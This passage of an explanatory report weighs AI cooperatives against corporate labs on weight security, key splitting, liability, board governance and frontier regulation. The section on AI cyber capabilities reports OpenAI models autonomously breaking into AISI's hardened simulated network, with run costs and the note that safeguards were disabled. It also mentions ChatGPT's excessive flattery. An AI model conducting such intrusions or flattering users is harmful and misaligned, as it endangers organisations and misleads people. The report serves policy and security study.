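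RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public message board. The French developer Mistral said in 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked a model. Both developers had already given outsiders copies, so the leakers apparently didn't have to break into either developer's network.

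RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the one before:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs and a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on a few monitored servers, and outside security reviews |
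| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, and supervised access for everyone |

In 2024 RAND said that security level 5 was not yet possible. A task force that includes security engineers from the frontier labs has since begun working out how to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard would keep each group of computers that handles the weights inside one building and require two people to authorise critical operations. It would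 also physically limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days.

A cooperative could follow most of these rules as easily as a company could, but some would be harder. A company can vet a handful of large investors, while a cooperative can't investigate ten million members and would have to vet mainly its directors, delegates and staff. The single-building rule would also be hard to combine with training across sites, as in Project Tapestry. Members may want to know how the model works, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can give away valuable know-how in a brief conversation. If each of 100 member organisations sent an engineer to technical meetings, the training methods might leak even if the weights stayed safe.

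### AI models that can break into company networks

Hackers no longer need a large team for every difficult attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what AI models can do unaided. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. In April, a model had beaten a small, weakly defended AISI network for the first time. Zero Energy is newer and has much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

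The simulated company did sensitive commercial research, as an AI cooperative would. The models started on a computer attached to its network, without login details for the systems they had to attack, and tried to gain administrative control of the research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had spent five months designing and building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

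A well-run lab would be harder to break into than AISI's test network. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks, that AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections, and that a badly configured router made the models' task easier. AISI had also disabled the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for such attacks.

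But the models can also attack real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 63% of the easy tasks in tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers of open-weight models may eventually match these abilities, and anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. In 2025 open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps as quickly.

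Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. This should help an organisation with one well-staffed site more than an organisation that has to protect copies at a thousand hospitals, because every site needs somebody to make the repairs. An attacker could try all thousand sites for about $168,000 at the median cost in AISI's test.

### Sharing votes without sharing copies

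Ten million people can vote on decisions about a model without any of them holding a copy. The security risk is that members who don't trust one another may each want their own copy so that nobody can cut them off, and Project Tapestry's partners would each have one.

Suppose a cooperative chooses five members as custodians of its model weights, and each has an independent 10% chance a year of letting a thief in. If only one custodian holds a full copy, the chance of theft is 10% a year. If all five hold full copies, the weights stay safe only if none of the custodians fails, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance of theft is then about 41% a year.

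The cooperative could also encrypt a stored copy of the model and divide the key so that any three custodians can unlock it together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. The cooperative represents the key as a number and picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each custodian gets a different point on the parabola. Any three of these points determine the parabola and therefore the key. Two points are consistent with every possible key, so someone who steals two learns nothing about it.

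A thief who already has the encrypted file would then have to breach at least three custodians:

| Custodians breached in a year | Calculation | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² | 0.81% |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 | 0.045% |
| All five | 0.1⁵ | 0.001% |

The total risk is about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the risk with one unprotected copy. However, the custodians have to replace their parts of the key regularly. If they do so every year, the chance of theft over five years is about 4%. If they never do, a thief can collect the parts one at a time, and the chance rises to 33%.

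The 0.9% figure also depends on the breaches being independent, which is unlikely. Custodians often use the same software, and a thief who finds a flaw in it could get into all five. If half of each custodian's 10% risk came from such a shared flaw, the chance of losing at least three parts of the key in a year would be about 5%. Choosing custodians in different countries, with different suppliers and staff, would reduce the weaknesses they share and make it harder for one government to demand three parts of the key.

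A more basic limit is that a divided key protects only a stored model, because computers have to decrypt the weights to answer requests. If the cooperative runs its model at one site with a 10% yearly risk and keeps the encrypted copy as a backup, nearly all of the combined risk of about 10.8% comes from the running model. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt weights only inside the processor, where even someone who controlled the rest of the computer couldn't read them, but they acknowledge that the chips now on sale fall short of this.

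Dividing the key can also delay urgent work. If each custodian has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, at least three will do so 94% of the time, so about one in 17 attempts to unlock the backup would take longer than an hour. Any three custodians could also block access by refusing, perhaps to win an unrelated dispute. Officers should therefore be able to stop the model without the key, and should need the key only to restore or move the backup.

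With a backup of this kind, members could restart the service elsewhere if the company running it cut them off, provided they had arranged for spare computers. This would give them some of the independence of holding their own copies, with much less risk of theft. The 41% risk in the example comes from having five full copies, so a corporate lab that gave copies to five cloud companies with the same weaknesses would face the same risk.

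### People who are harmed but have no vote

Members can dismiss a cooperative's directors, which makes the directors answerable for harm that members suffer. If OpenAI had been a user cooperative in 2025, users who disliked ChatGPT's excessive flattery could have voted to dismiss its directors. But many of the women and children whose images people sexualised with Grok were not Grok users, so they would have had no vote if a user cooperative had owned it.

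Members may even profit from harming outsiders. Suppose 100 banks own a model that screens loan applications, and it rejects 20,000 people a year who would have repaid. If correcting the model cost the banks $100 million in total and the extra loans earned them only $30 million, they would lose $70 million by correcting it. An investor-owned lab would have little reason to correct it either, since the banks would be its customers. The cooperative could give consumer groups seats on its board, but a few seats would not be enough to outvote the banks.

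Directors' legal duties give outsiders little help. In most countries, directors of both companies and cooperatives owe their main duties to the organisation itself. If they act carelessly, the organisation can usually sue them, and sometimes its owners can sue on its behalf, but an injured outsider normally has to sue the organisation. In Britain, courts can disqualify directors of companies and, since 2014, directors of cooperatives.

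### Liability and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies and cooperatives in the same way, because it defines a provider as any person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it on the European market under their own name, even for free. Providers have had to document their models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their computers from attack. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train is in this group.

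Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine AI model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million, or nine months' income, for a cooperative with a turnover of €20 million. The Commission must, however, keep fines proportionate. A cooperative that only runs other developers' models, like the Inference Cooperative, is generally not their provider and avoids most of the duties these fines enforce.

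The AI Act doesn't compensate victims, but a separate European directive on defective products lets people claim for injury or property damage without proving negligence. The directive covers software as well as physical goods, so a patient injured by a defective medical model wouldn't have to show which of the cooperative's engineers had been careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

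Cooperatives are no harder to sue than companies, but they may be less able to pay. Members, like shareholders, normally lose no more than they put in. If a court awards victims €300 million and the cooperative has only €30 million, the victims may recover just 10%. The same would be true of an equally small investor-owned company, but the large labs have far more money. A cooperative could buy insurance, but insurers may refuse to cover a disaster whose scale they can't estimate.

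Shipowners solved a similar problem through member-owned insurers called P&I clubs, which cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims from outsiders, including those for oil spills. If claims exceed what a club has collected, it can charge its members more. AI cooperatives could require large members to make similar payments. A hospital that might have to pay $5 million after another member's mistake would have a strong reason to insist on inspections, but it might also decide not to join.

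Voting can also make it unclear who is responsible inside the cooperative. If members vote 60 to 40 to release a model early and the model injures someone, the directors can blame the members, who are not personally liable. This is another reason for members to vote only on the tests a model must pass. If named officers certified the results, investigators would know whose decision to examine.

### The Co-op Group's failure in 2013

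The Co-op Group, the British retailer that contained a cyberattack in 2025, nearly collapsed in 2013 because its directors couldn't properly supervise its managers. That June its subsidiary, the Co-operative Bank, announced that it needed another £1.5 billion of capital to absorb losses. The Group couldn't supply it all, so bondholders, including American hedge funds, exchanged debt for shares and owned 70% of the bank by the end of the year. The Group lost £2.5 billion in 2013.

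Much of the trouble dated from the bank's 2009 merger with Britannia, a building society that had made risky loans on commercial property. Christopher Kelly, a former civil servant who reviewed the failure, found that the bank had not examined those loans properly before the merger. It had also spent heavily on a computer system that it later abandoned. The bank's chairman from 2010 was Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience. In November 2013 he told members of parliament that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when it actually had about £47 billion.

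Paul Myners, a former Treasury minister who had also chaired Marks and Spencer, reviewed how the whole Group was governed. Nearly all of its about 20 directors had risen through layers of elected local and regional committees or represented other cooperatives. Winning committee elections is a poor test of whether someone can judge a bank merger, and Myners concluded in May 2014 that this system put people on the board who lacked the skills and experience to challenge the executives.

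Myners wanted independent professionals to fill the board, and a separate council to represent members. Many of the elected representatives objected, and he left the board before finishing his review. In August 2014 members approved a compromise. The new board had 11 seats, for an independent chair, five other independent directors, two executives and three directors nominated by members. A council of 100 elected members would hold the board to account. The reform brought in expertise but gave members less direct choice. In the first election for the members' seats, in 2015, there were only three approved candidates for the three places.

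More expertise might not have saved the Co-operative Bank. Regulators had insisted that two experienced financiers serve as deputy chairs under Flowers, and the bank still ran short of capital. The Royal Bank of Scotland, an investor-owned bank with a board full of business leaders, made a similar mistake on a far larger scale. In 2007 it led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after receiving what regulators later described as two folders and a CD of information. The British government had to put £45.5 billion into rescuing it, whereas the Co-operative Bank's rescue used no public money.

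Boeing's directors included experienced executives, but they neglected safety. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, partly because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that no board committee was responsible for safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

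These cases are famous because they went badly, so they don't show whether cooperative boards fail more often. They do suggest that an AI cooperative shouldn't fill its board only by popular election. Members could elect a council, which would appoint directors who met published requirements in security, machine learning and finance. The council would also need the power to dismiss directors, and its own technical advisers so that it didn't depend on the directors for the information it used to judge them.

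### Rules that apply to every owner

If the main dangers are stolen weights, careless testing and unpaid damages, a government could address them by law without changing who owns the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes such legislation for the United States. It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would go ahead.

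AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes a plan under which a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes requiring frontier developers to protect their weights against outsiders and their own staff.

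Several of these rules would suit a cooperative. Evaluators inside the lab could report dangers to members, who otherwise hear mostly from managers. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also give members time to vote on how to use a new model, since such a vote takes weeks. The delay would not put a cooperative at a competitive disadvantage if every lab had to wait equally long, though corporate labs often regard such delays as a drawback of democratic control.

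David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares it to drug companies writing approval rules so expensive that nobody could sell cheaper generics. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. This makes it less likely that the plan favours Anthropic over its closest rivals, though all three could still gain an advantage over newcomers.

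When Sacks made a similar charge in August, Amodei replied that a regulation's effect depends on its contents, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). For example, if audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year regardless of the developer's size, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a cooperative with $100 million would spend half. Rules that applied only to frontier models would spare a small service such as Transkribus, and a cooperative that had raised $10 billion for a model could afford to comply.

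A regulator's power to block releases could hurt cooperatives more than the fees. If a regulator stopped the release of the most capable open models, the Inference Cooperative's members would have to use weaker ones or pay a corporate lab for access. The regulator might still be right to do so, since a release can't be undone. It could reduce the damage to competition by letting vetted cooperatives run a restricted model at a secure site.

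Regulators also need the people and legal powers to do this work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examines a plan OpenAI published in June and finds that most of what would make it work doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's proposed evaluator couldn't block a model, while Anthropic's framework would let the government do so. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation in the United States has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. They would still face opposition from the White House.

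SWIFT's owners worked under central bank oversight for decades, so member ownership is compatible with outside inspection. Regulation can set a minimum standard of security and make any owner liable for harm, but it doesn't give users a vote on what a model is for or who may use it. A strong regulator could also abuse its power. A government that could block any training run could use that power against a lab that had refused to work for its armed forces, and it could do the same to a cooperative.
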